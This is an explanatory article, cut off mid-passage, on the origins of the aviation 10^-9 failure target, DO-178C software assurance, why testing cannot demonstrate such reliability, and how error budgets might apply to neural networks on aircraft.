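# The 10^-9 Failure Target in Aviation, DO-178C, and Whether Machine Learning Reliability Can Be Quantified

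## The 10^-9 target and why DO-178C gives software no failure rate

When large civil airplanes are certified, the usual benchmark for system failures that would destroy the airplane is 10^-9 per flight hour, or one occurrence in a billion hours. It comes from US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same value. Software on those airplanes comes under a different document, DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA publishes jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. DO-178C contains no failure rates. A safety analyst can estimate the probability that a pump will break in the next hour, but has no corresponding number for the software that controls the pump.

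This arrangement is now in question because engineers want to use neural networks on aircraft. A reviewer can't check a network trained on examples line by line against detailed requirements, because it has none, but its mistakes are easy to count and express as a rate. Some researchers have therefore proposed setting a statistical bound on the network's failures and fitting it into the 10^-9 framework. Whether this can work depends on what the 10^-9 target covers and why the aviation community excluded software from it.

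### What the number covers

The current guidance is the FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It describes one acceptable way to comply with section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations for transport airplanes, and is not legally binding. Its basic unit is the failure condition, which is a state of the aircraft that is caused by one or more failures or errors and affects the aircraft or the people in it. For example, a leaking valve is a failure that may contribute to the loss of all hydraulic power, which is a failure condition. A manufacturer considers what would happen if each function of the airplane stopped or malfunctioned, and assigns every resulting failure condition to one of five severity classes.

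| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins, slight increase in crew workload | Probable | On the order of 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10^-5 or less |
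| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | On the order of 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10^-9 or less |

"Extremely improbable" is defined in words as well as numbers. It describes a condition that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of the type. The average probability per flight hour is the number of times the condition is expected to occur over that life, divided by the total hours the airplanes are expected to fly. In practice, analysts calculate the probability for one flight of typical length and divide it by the flight's length in hours. If a condition can arise only in a certain phase, such as landing, the FAA requires it to meet the figure as a probability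 per flight, so that an applicant cannot lower the result by averaging the risk over hours of cruise. Because the target is "on the order of" 10^-9, a calculated value up to three times that figure can still pass.

Analysts calculate a rate as low as 10^-9 from the failure rates of individual parts. In a worked example in the circular, a flight lasts 2.5 hours, and one way the failure condition can occur is for two parts to fail on the same flight. One part has a failure rate of 2 × 10^-5 per hour and the other 10^-6 per hour, so their chances of failing during the flight are 5 × 10^-5 and 2.5 × 10^-6. The product is 1.25 × 10^-10 per flight, or 5 × 10^-11 per flight hour. Service data can support the rates of the two parts, but the combined rate is far too low for an airline to measure, and the calculation is valid only if the two failures are independent.

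### Where it comes from

The value goes back to Concorde. As the FAA recounts in an appendix to the circular, the British Civil Aviation Authority wrote a standard for that airplane in the 1960s and took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that hazards in the design of systems accounted for 10 percent of such accidents. Severe accidents from that source should therefore stay below

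10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 per flight hour.

The Concorde standard applied this figure to all catastrophic failure conditions together and set no number for any one of them. But adding up every hazard on an airplane proved onerous and somewhat impractical. In the general British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the authority accordingly assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share:

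10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the British scheme in its first circular, AC 25.1309-1 of September 1982, but with three classes of function (non-essential, essential and critical) instead of the four British hazard classes. AC 25.1309-1A followed in June 1988, as American and European regulators aligned their requirements, although only the European regulators kept a separate hazardous class. The 2024 circular has that class too. It accompanies a new rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on September 26, 2024 and revised criteria that dated from 1970. Much of the rule concerns latent failures, which are not apparent when they occur and can remain undetected until a second failure. The FAA left the probability values unchanged because airplanes designed to meet them, and to be fail-safe, have been acceptably safe in service.

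The computer scientist John Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) derives the same figure another way. Rushby assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10^7 hours in all. With 10 systems and 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions in each, there are again 100 conditions, and if none is to occur in the life of the fleet, each must stay near 10^-9 per hour. Rushby observes that recent types have production runs in the thousands and fly more, and the derivation does not hold for fleets that large. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft on the same schedule would fly about 5 × 10^8 hours, and 100 conditions at exactly 10^-9 would produce some 50 catastrophes, which does not meet the requirement of "not anticipated to occur". Those types also have a better safety record than the calculation assumes. The 10^-9 figure is best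 regarded as a convention that has worked.

The FAA attaches conditions to the 10^-9 target that matter for extending it to software. No single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, whatever its probability, so a part with a proven failure rate of 10^-12 per hour would still be unacceptable if its failure alone could cause a crash. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree cannot happen, but applicants may not use probabilities to argue for it. A calculated value of 10^-9 is also insufficient if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur. The FAA offers its probability values only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and says they are not accident-rate goals or expectations.

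Like software, crew error has no failure rate in this scheme. The FAA also considers numerical estimates of it infeasible, and asks applicants to rely on specialists, simulators and flight tests to show that pilots will notice a problem and deal with it in time.

### Random failures and development errors

Random failures are well suited to statistical control. They are physical, such as a worn bearing or a corroded connector, and engineers can estimate how often they happen given enough similar parts. A development error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. It is present in every copy from the start but has no effect until a particular input or state triggers it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that mishandles February 29. If started on March 1, 2016, it would have run without fault for 35,040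 hours, then failed on February 29, 2020.

Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, whose position Daniels and Tudor set out to rebut, think software can still have a failure rate. They concede that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those exact circumstances recur. But nobody knows when the circumstances will arise, so from the outside the failures form a random process. This is a fair point, and the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence of this kind. However, the rate then applies to the program together with a stream of inputs. A bearing's failure rate also depends on how it is used, but a single new input can take a program from never failing to always failing. Daniels and Tudor cite the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, where a modest change in operating conditions from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behavior.

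Redundancy also helps less with software. Two pumps seldom break in the same minute, but two computers running the same program on the same input make the same mistake. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and it lists errors in requirements, design and implementation among the possible common causes. The applicant therefore cannot multiply failure rates for two copies of one program, as was done for two ordinary parts to get 5 × 10^-11.

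The FAA addresses development errors through development assurance, which is planned, documented work to prevent, find and correct them, with rigor set by the severity of what could go wrong. Exhaustive tests and direct inspection may still be enough for a simple system. The FAA relies on development assurance for complex or highly integrated systems because testing them exhaustively may be impossible, if nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, if there are too many tests to run. For software, the circular refers applicants to DO-178.

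Daniels and Tudor quote two passages on failure rates from DO-178C. Developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", so safety assessors cannot use levels in the way they use hardware failure rates. DO-178C also offers no guidance on the many published methods for predicting reliability from development data, such as the rate at which a team detects defects, because those available in 2011 "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". A better method could change that judgement, but the statement about levels would still hold, because a level records how much work the developers did and how carefully others checked it, and no amount of work converts by itself into failures per hour. Testing might offer a more direct way to measure a failure rate, but demonstrating 10^-9 would take prohibitively long.

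### How DO-178C works

The system safety assessment, not the developer, determines the software level. According to *DesCert* (2022), the levels follow the severity classes, from Level A for software whose anomalous behavior could lead to a catastrophic failure condition to Level E for software whose anomalous behavior would have no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the software must meet. An objective is something to achieve, such as source code that complies with its requirements, and the developer may propose how to achieve it. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

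DO-178C has 71, 69, 62 and 26 objectives for Levels A to D, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). Rushby's counts of 66, 65, 57 and 28 are for DO-178B, the 1992 edition.

| Software level | Severity of failure condition | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
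| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | None | None | None |

The larger totals do not make DO-178C a stricter standard. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) describes a revision meant to proceed "without raising the bar". The committee's work was partly to make hidden objectives explicit.

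*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA that reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C, is the most useful guide to what each level requires. At Level D, the developer must show that the high-level software requirements comply with the system requirements, and that the finished code complies with those high-level requirements and is robust with respect to them. Level C adds the layers in between, which are the detailed low-level requirements and the source code that programmers write from them. Level B adds independence, meaning that someone other than the developer must carry out a dozen or so of the checks. Level A extends independence to more checks and requires the most thorough structural coverage. Throughout, the developer must maintain traceability, a record linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. A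 reviewer can follow these links in either direction to find untested requirements.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Statement coverage means that every statement has run at least once. Decision coverage also requires every branch point to have gone each way. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a program acts only when A and B are both true, three tests are enough: one with both true, one with only A false, and one with only B false. Testers must derive the tests from the requirements and then measure coverage on the code. Rushby points out that, besides making testing thorough, this forces the requirements to be nearly as detailed as the code and exposes code that no requirement can reach.

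### More evidence of correctness, fewer failures?

Rushby also questions why more evidence that a program is correct should support a lower failure rate. Each severity class has a tolerable rate of occurrence, such as 10^-9 or 10^-7, but the objectives at the corresponding software levels all concern correctness, and higher levels just have more of them. In DO-178C, Level A has only two more objectives than Level B and some additional independence requirements, yet its tolerable probability of failure is 100 times lower.

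In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, every difference between Levels B and A concerns confidence in the evidence. For many objectives, they could find no stated reason why meeting them is enough. The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to compile a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed little on why, and even less on why a given objective belongs to a given level. Rushby adopts a solution that Littlewood and other researchers had introduced more than a decade earlier. It uses the probability of perfection, which is the degree of belief that a program will never fail in operation, however long it runs.

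Without an agreed argument, defenders of DO-178C can appeal to its record. Rushby reported in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error, but he doubted that this showed a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour. Software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several incidents, and the programs involved had flown far less than 10^9 hours. The overall failure rate of recent software might therefore be 10^-7 per hour or worse. The good record may also be due to careful investigation of every accident, slow change between generations of aircraft, and the companies' long experience and safety culture. Outsiders can hardly separate the effect of the standard from these influences, because the companies do not publish their internal data.

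Daniels and Tudor are more confident. In nearly 30 years of service under DO-178B and its successor, they find no hull loss in passenger service that investigators ascribed to software developed under these standards failing to implement its requirements correctly. A fleet of 27,012 commercial jets, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate 10^9 hours in about 12 years. But those hours are spread across many types of aircraft and many versions of many programs, so any one version has far fewer. The record is good evidence that the practice as a whole works, but it cannot establish a 10^-9 failure rate for a particular program.

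The wording of their claim also matters because of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, on October 29, 2018 and March 10, 2019. The airplane's new Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabilizer to lower the nose when a sensor indicated too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Indonesian investigators found that a faulty reading from one such sensor had triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, according to AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures* (2019). All 189 people on board died. The FAA's official summary of its 737 MAX review (2022) lists the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second.

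The software did what its requirements prescribed, as Daniels and Tudor stress, and those requirements led to full nose-down trim after a sensor failure. The trouble began when Boeing's hazard assessment rated unintended stabilizer movement by MCAS as major in the normal flight envelope. According to the Indonesian report, in a passage reproduced by AirInsight, this rating did not require a more rigorous analysis. The rating relied on assumptions about how the crew would respond, which turned out to be incorrect, in the report's words as given in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. A major failure condition need only be remote, on the order of 10^-5 per flight hour, and the ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions. Because Boeing had misclassified the condition, neither the 10^-9 figure nor the ban applied to it.

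Daniels and Tudor's claim is consistent with the 737 MAX accidents because it covers only software that violates its requirements. They call requirements the weak link and give older examples. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway partly because its software, as specified, held back the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear struts registered weight. Rushby concluded in 2011 that essentially all flight software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178C offers limited protection against improper requirements. Holloway and Graydon explain that its objectives ensure that software correctly implements the requirements the system engineers provide. They add that correct software is safe only if a separate safety assessment has got those requirements and the software level right.

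## Why testing cannot show that software meets the target

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, both at NASA's Langley Research Center, worked out how much testing it would take to show that a program meets a target near 10^-9. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they concluded that no practical amount is enough, either for a single program or for several programs that vote on each output. A program might still meet the target, but its developers could not show this by testing it.

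### From random inputs to a failure rate

Butler and Finelli treat a program's failures as random because nobody can predict when the inputs that trigger them will arrive. A control program runs in a loop and often reads new inputs 10 to 100 times a second. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, the program gets through one input without failing with probability 1 - p. With K inputs per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

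1 - (1 - p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 - e^(-Ktp).

The approximation is accurate because p is tiny and the number of inputs is huge. It gives the program a constant failure rate of Kp per hour, which an analyst could in principle treat like the failure rate of a pump. But at 10 inputs per second, p can be at most 2.78 × 10^-15 if the probability of failure over a 10-hour flight is to stay within 10^-9.

### How long a test would take

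The most direct test is to run copies of the system under operating conditions and wait for failures. In Butler and Finelli's main example, the system must have a failure probability of 10^-9 over a 10-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. The FAA's target of 10^-9 per hour is 10 times less strict, but waiting for failures is impractical for either target.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure at 10^-9 per 10-hour mission | Expected wait at 10^-9 per hour |
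|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 114,155 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 11 years |

Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than 10 copies. If a test stops at the first failure and has a 5 percent chance of rejecting a system that meets the target, it has a better than even chance of accepting one that fails 10 times as often as the target allows. Waiting for three failures cuts the chance of accepting such a system to about 1 percent, but the test would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

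A program with failure probability p per trial passes n trials in a row with probability (1 - p)^n, or about e^(-np), which drops to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. After 3/p trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure probability is no higher than p, in the sense that a worse program would have failed by then at least 95 percent of the time. 99 percent confidence requires about 4.6/p trials. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, apply the same rule to hours of continuous operation. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 10^-9 per hour, a tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years to fly that many hours. Daniels and Tudor add that any failure restarts the count, and so does any change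 to the software unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian argument, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose a program has run for t0 hours without failure. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

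t0 / (t0 + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99 percent chance of surviving the next 10 hours but only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving 10^9 hours, it must already have run for 10^9 hours without failure. An observer with a strong prior belief in the program's reliability needs less testing, but the result then depends almost entirely on that belief. If the goal is an even chance of surviving 10^6 hours and the test lasts only 10^3, the observer must essentially believe in the 10^6-hour figure before the test begins.

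Littlewood and Strigini found the same distrust of reliability estimates in DO-178A, from 1985, and in a 1992 draft of DO-178B, so DO-178 did not get its approach from either paper. They shared the distrust, but thought that the good practice these documents recommended in place of estimates fell far short of the assurance needed.

### Slow systems and fast simulations

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs. Such a system has few chances to fail, so it needs far fewer tests. If R is the time it takes to test one input, K is the input rate, and Q is the permitted failure probability over t hours, the expected test time is RKt/Q. With R at 0.1 seconds, the expected time for the 10-hour mission falls from 1.14 million years at 10 inputs per second to 32 years at one input per hour, and to 16 days at one per month. But flight control computers read their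 inputs about 10 times a second or faster. Slower systems also tend to do more computing on each input, so R rises as K falls. And the tester must check every answer, which can take longer than producing it.

Testing has worked for nuclear protection systems, which act only on rare demands and have looser targets. About 46,000 demands without a failure are needed for 99 percent confidence that the probability of failure is no higher than 10^-4 per demand. Littlewood (2000) reports in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers ran such a test for the Sizewell B reactor in Britain.

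Cheap computing has since weakened the part of the argument that rests on cost. A million simulated copies running in real time would accumulate 3 billion hours in 125 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible. They point out that the main doubts are then whether testers can trust the test equipment and the oracle, which is the means of deciding if each output is correct. The choice of inputs is a further problem, because a test for 10^-9 needs a simulator that is accurate about events that almost nobody has seen. If the program mishandles a situation that arises once in 100 million flight hours, its failure rate is at least 10^-8 per hour, but no number of simulated hours will reveal this if the simulator's designers did not think of that situation.

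### Extrapolating from bugs already fixed

Reliability growth models are meant to estimate the reliability of a program's latest version without testing that version at length. Developers test the program, fix the bug behind each failure, and record how long each new version runs before failing. They then fit a curve to these times and extrapolate to the latest version.

Butler and Finelli estimated how long such testing would take for six programs from an earlier experiment. In program A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 as programmers removed bugs, and the fitted curve shows each fix dividing that probability by about four. To get below 2.78 × 10^-15, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the 23rd would appear only about once in 10^14 inputs. At 0.1 seconds per input, finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs,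 finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that the curve holds for 11 orders of magnitude beyond the data.

Testing tends to reveal the bugs that cause failures most often first. Later ones are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total test time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

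Littlewood thinks the last fix raises a more serious objection, because it applies at any level of reliability. A fix can introduce a new fault, and the earlier trend doesn't show how bad that fault might be. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free time since the repair, which means the tester again needs 3/p trials.

### Voting among several versions

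Engineers reach 10^-9 with hardware by using redundant parts, and N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, and a voter takes the majority output. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two of them fail on the same input. If they fail independently, each with probability p, the probability of this is

3p^2 - 2p^3 ≈ 3p^2.

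For p = 10^-6, the result is 3 × 10^-12 per input, or 1.08 × 10^-8 per hour at one input per second. That is still more than 10 times the target, but the individual failure probabilities used to calculate it are large enough to measure by testing.

The calculation is invalid if the versions tend to fail together. In that case, Butler and Finelli can only place the hourly failure probability between zero and about 10^-2, roughly the chance that any one of the three versions fails. To narrow the range, a tester would have to measure how often two versions fail on the same input. But for the system to meet 10^-9, joint failures must be at least that rare, so measuring them takes as long as the original life test.

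A shorter test can be misleading. Suppose each version fails once in 10^5 hours and joint failures occur at a rate of 10^-7 per hour. If the versions failed independently, the system failure rate would be 3 × 10^-10 per hour, so the system is over 300 times less reliable than calculated. A 100-year test would still most likely show no joint failure.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted 28th version. The average failure probability was 0.0007 per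 input, and six versions never failed. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about 10 times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and eight versions failed on two of them.

Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these.

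Versions can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version has a 50 percent chance of failing on it but never fails on other inputs. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 4 million, but they actually fail together on one in 4,000.

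Knight and Leveson studied a single problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, and they did not conclude that voting is useless. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data by Les Hatton, who found that voting among three versions improved reliability by a factor of five to nine on average. Butler and Finelli's example requires a factor of over 300,000. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with many versions of a program because language models have made them much cheaper to write. But the lower cost does not make rare joint failures easier to measure.

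### Is the failure probability constant?

Daniels and Tudor reject the premise that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. Besides their leap-year example, they describe a program whose counter returns to zero after reaching 65,535, causing a wrong output. The program works 65,535 times in a row and is certain to fail the next time. They also argue that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that one copy will run for two hours. This is a serious objection to replacing long tests with many short simulations.

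In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies that the example of the counter breaks the method's rules. A statistician must first define a trial, including its starting state, and must have reason to think that earlier trials do not affect later ones. If the tester clears the memory before each trial, the counter always starts at zero. Emergency shutdown devices for reactors can meet this condition.

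Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but the conditions it requires are hard to meet in flight. A flight control program may carry stored values from one cycle to the next, so successive inputs are not separate trials. A tester could instead count each flight as one trial if the computer starts every flight in the same state. The input to each trial is then the flight's entire sequence of readings, which will hardly ever recur.

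Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection of failures and future inputs with exactly the same distribution as past ones, because a single difference in the inputs can cause a failure that the record gave no reason to expect. For example, some programs have a maintenance mode that a special combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but sometimes occurs in the new use, the program will fail. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors turned on a GPS jammer.

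This dispute makes little difference at 10^-9. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure probability changes during a mission, testers must estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing. Ladkin (2016) defends statistical methods in the slides *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, but lists commercial flight control among the cases where they do not work.

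### The probability of perfection

Another response is to stop claiming a tiny failure rate and claim that the program probably has no faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the calculation. Let P be the probability of perfection, and let p now be the probability that an imperfect program fails on any one flight. The chance of surviving n flights is

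P + (1 - P)(1 - p)^n.

The first term does not shrink as n grows, because a perfect program survives any number of flights.

Suppose a fleet makes 10^8 flights, and an imperfect program has a probability p = 10^-6 of failing on each one. (The Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights by 2014.) A program known to be imperfect would fail about 100 times on average, and its chance of never failing would be e^-100, which is effectively zero. If the program has a probability P = 0.99 of being perfect, its chance of never failing is 0.99. The remaining 1 percent risk can be equivalent to the 10^-9 target, because a failure condition with a rate of exactly 10^-9 per hour also has about a 1 percent chance of ever occurring in a fleet that flies 10^7 hours in total.

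Regulators also want protection in case the program is imperfect. Nobody knows p in advance, so Rushby and colleagues assume the most pessimistic value. Under that assumption, the 1,000 or so test flights before certification are too few to support a prediction about 10^8 flights. They suggest that certification initially needs to justify confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are in service. In the example, the program has a 99.999 percent chance of completing its first 1,000 passenger flights without a failure. Each failure-free period then supports a prediction about the next, larger one. After a million flights without a failure, P rises from 0.99 to about 0.996 by Bayes' rule. They consider this a realistic account of how aviation certification already works, though it means airlines collect some of the evidence with passengers on board.

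All of this depends on P, and there is little evidence for its value. One source of evidence is the development method's track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all n previous projects, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 0.92, and it takes 98 to reach 0.99. If success means perfection, each of those 98 programs needs a very long service record to show that it succeeded. The projects must also be similar, and there is no convincing way to measure their similarity.

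Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that the program meets its specification, can provide stronger evidence. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) thinks an assessor could plausibly assign a probability of about 10^-4 to imperfection caused by a wrong formal specification. Gaps in the analysis would add a similar amount, and errors in the proof tools 10^-5 or less. These are judgements about small, simple programs, such as a monitor that watches a complex system and intervenes when it becomes unsafe. If the complex system fails with probability 10^-4 and the monitor is imperfect with probability 10^-4, multiplying the two gives 10^-8. This is legitimate, unlike multiplying two failure rates, because perfection is a fixed property of the monitor and does not vary with the difficulty of the input.

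However, Rushby's estimates do not account for wrong requirements, the main weakness in flight software. Perfection, unlike correctness, depends on having the right requirements, so even a valid proof that the 737 MAX's MCAS software met its requirements would not have shown it to be perfect.

Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers to estimate P. Certifiers could estimate, for example, how many of 100 systems that met a certain group of DO-178C objectives might ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. Researchers could also count the systems in service that have never failed in this way. Both approaches have weaknesses. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting even basic data, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such data, P is largely a matter of expert opinion. P also can't help with a component known to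 make dangerous mistakes, such as a neural network with a measured rate of them, because P is then zero and the chance of survival falls toward zero as the number of flights grows.

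## Giving a neural network an error budget and testing it

Developers expect a neural network to get some inputs wrong, so they cannot argue from its probability of perfection. Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, until its answers match most of a large set of examples. Developers then judge the network by how often it answers new examples correctly.

DO-178C's methods are also much less effective for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements. Structural coverage becomes uninformative because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, instead starts from an aircraft system's safety objectives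 and works out what error rate its network may have.

### What a network's failure probability means

Once training has ended, a typical network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer. As with a conventional program, its failures are random only because nobody knows which inputs will arrive. Pai defines the network's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

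Pr(failure) = sum of Pr(x) over all inputs x that the network gets wrong.

Suppose a network misreads only signs half covered by snow, and these make up one in 10,000 of the signs that airplanes encounter. Its failure probability is then 10^-4, but it would be zero in a country without snow.

Pai shows that for yes-or-no decisions this quantity equals the generalization error, which is the expected error on new inputs drawn from a stated distribution, counting a wrong answer as one and a right answer as zero. Safety analysts can therefore use results from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a trained model performs on new data.

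### From flight hours to single images

Pai's example, adapted from a 2024 study by Dmitriev and colleagues, is a system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a restricted area of an airport. A camera films the view ahead, and a network checks each image for a No Entry sign. The pilots are also watching for signs, so a missing or false warning is only a minor failure condition, with a target of 10^-3 per flight hour.

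Analysts divide this allowance among the parts of the system with a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that can lead to the condition. Fault trees normally leave out software errors, but Pai includes the network's errors and treats them like random hardware failures. Pai allots missed signs 4 × 10^-4 per flight, a tenth of what the target would permit over the assumed four-hour flight. An airplane passes two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10^-4, in effect the budget for one encounter with a sign.

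The network gets several chances to see each sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, an airplane covers about 46 meters while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. If the system must work from 85 meters away, about 19 meters remain for detection, which the airplane crosses in 1.2 seconds. The system examines 12 images in this window and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If p is the probability of failing on one image, and failures are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

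sum from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 - p)^(12 - i),

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result is 2 × 10^-4 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the result down to 5 × 10^-5. A network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten thus appears to meet a budget of two misses in 10,000 encounters.

This improvement depends on the network's failures being independent from one image to the next. Twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light, and whatever hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network detects the sign in all 12 images or in none. The system then misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget. Much weaker dependence would still exceed the budget. Suppose glare makes the network fail on every image in 1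 percent of encounters, and it fails independently on 9.1 percent of images in the rest. Its average failure rate per image is still 0.1, but the system misses about one sign in 100, or 50 times the budget.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but says he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that testers must verify the system on realistic sequences of images. This is reasonable, but the per-image requirement then offers little assurance by itself, since the network in the glare example satisfies it. Testers have to check the budget of 2 × 10^-4 directly, on whole encounters.

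The example is also six orders of magnitude away from the catastrophic target. With p = 0.02, the formula gives a probability of 9 × 10^-10 per encounter. Testing a network on a few thousand images can show that it fails on no more than 2 percent of them, so if the independence assumption were sound, a few hours of testing could support a claim near 10^-9.

### How much data a bound requires

EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops autonomous flight software, ran two joint projects on how to assure neural networks. Their 2020 report proposed a W-shaped development process, which adds a cycle of data preparation, training and verification to the usual V-shaped sequence of requirements, design and testing. It also considered how a safety assessment could use guarantees about generalization. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues,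 2024) reports on the second project, which ran from 2020 to 2021 and dealt with running the network on aircraft hardware and monitoring its inputs.

A generalization bound limits how much worse a network can perform on new inputs than on the data used to train it. In a simple version, N is the number of different networks that training could have produced and n is the number of independent training examples. With probability at least 1 - δ,

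true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The bound has to cover every possible network because training picks the one that fits the examples best, and its low training error may be partly luck. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, ln N is about 22 million. With a million training images, the margin is 3.3, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take 1.1 billion images. More refined bounds can be tighter, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that EASA warns in its guidance that they are often too loose for large networks.

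A separate test set avoids this problem, because the network is already fixed when the tester draws the samples. For n independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality states that the probability of the true error rate exceeding the measured one by more than ε is at most

e^(-2nε^2).

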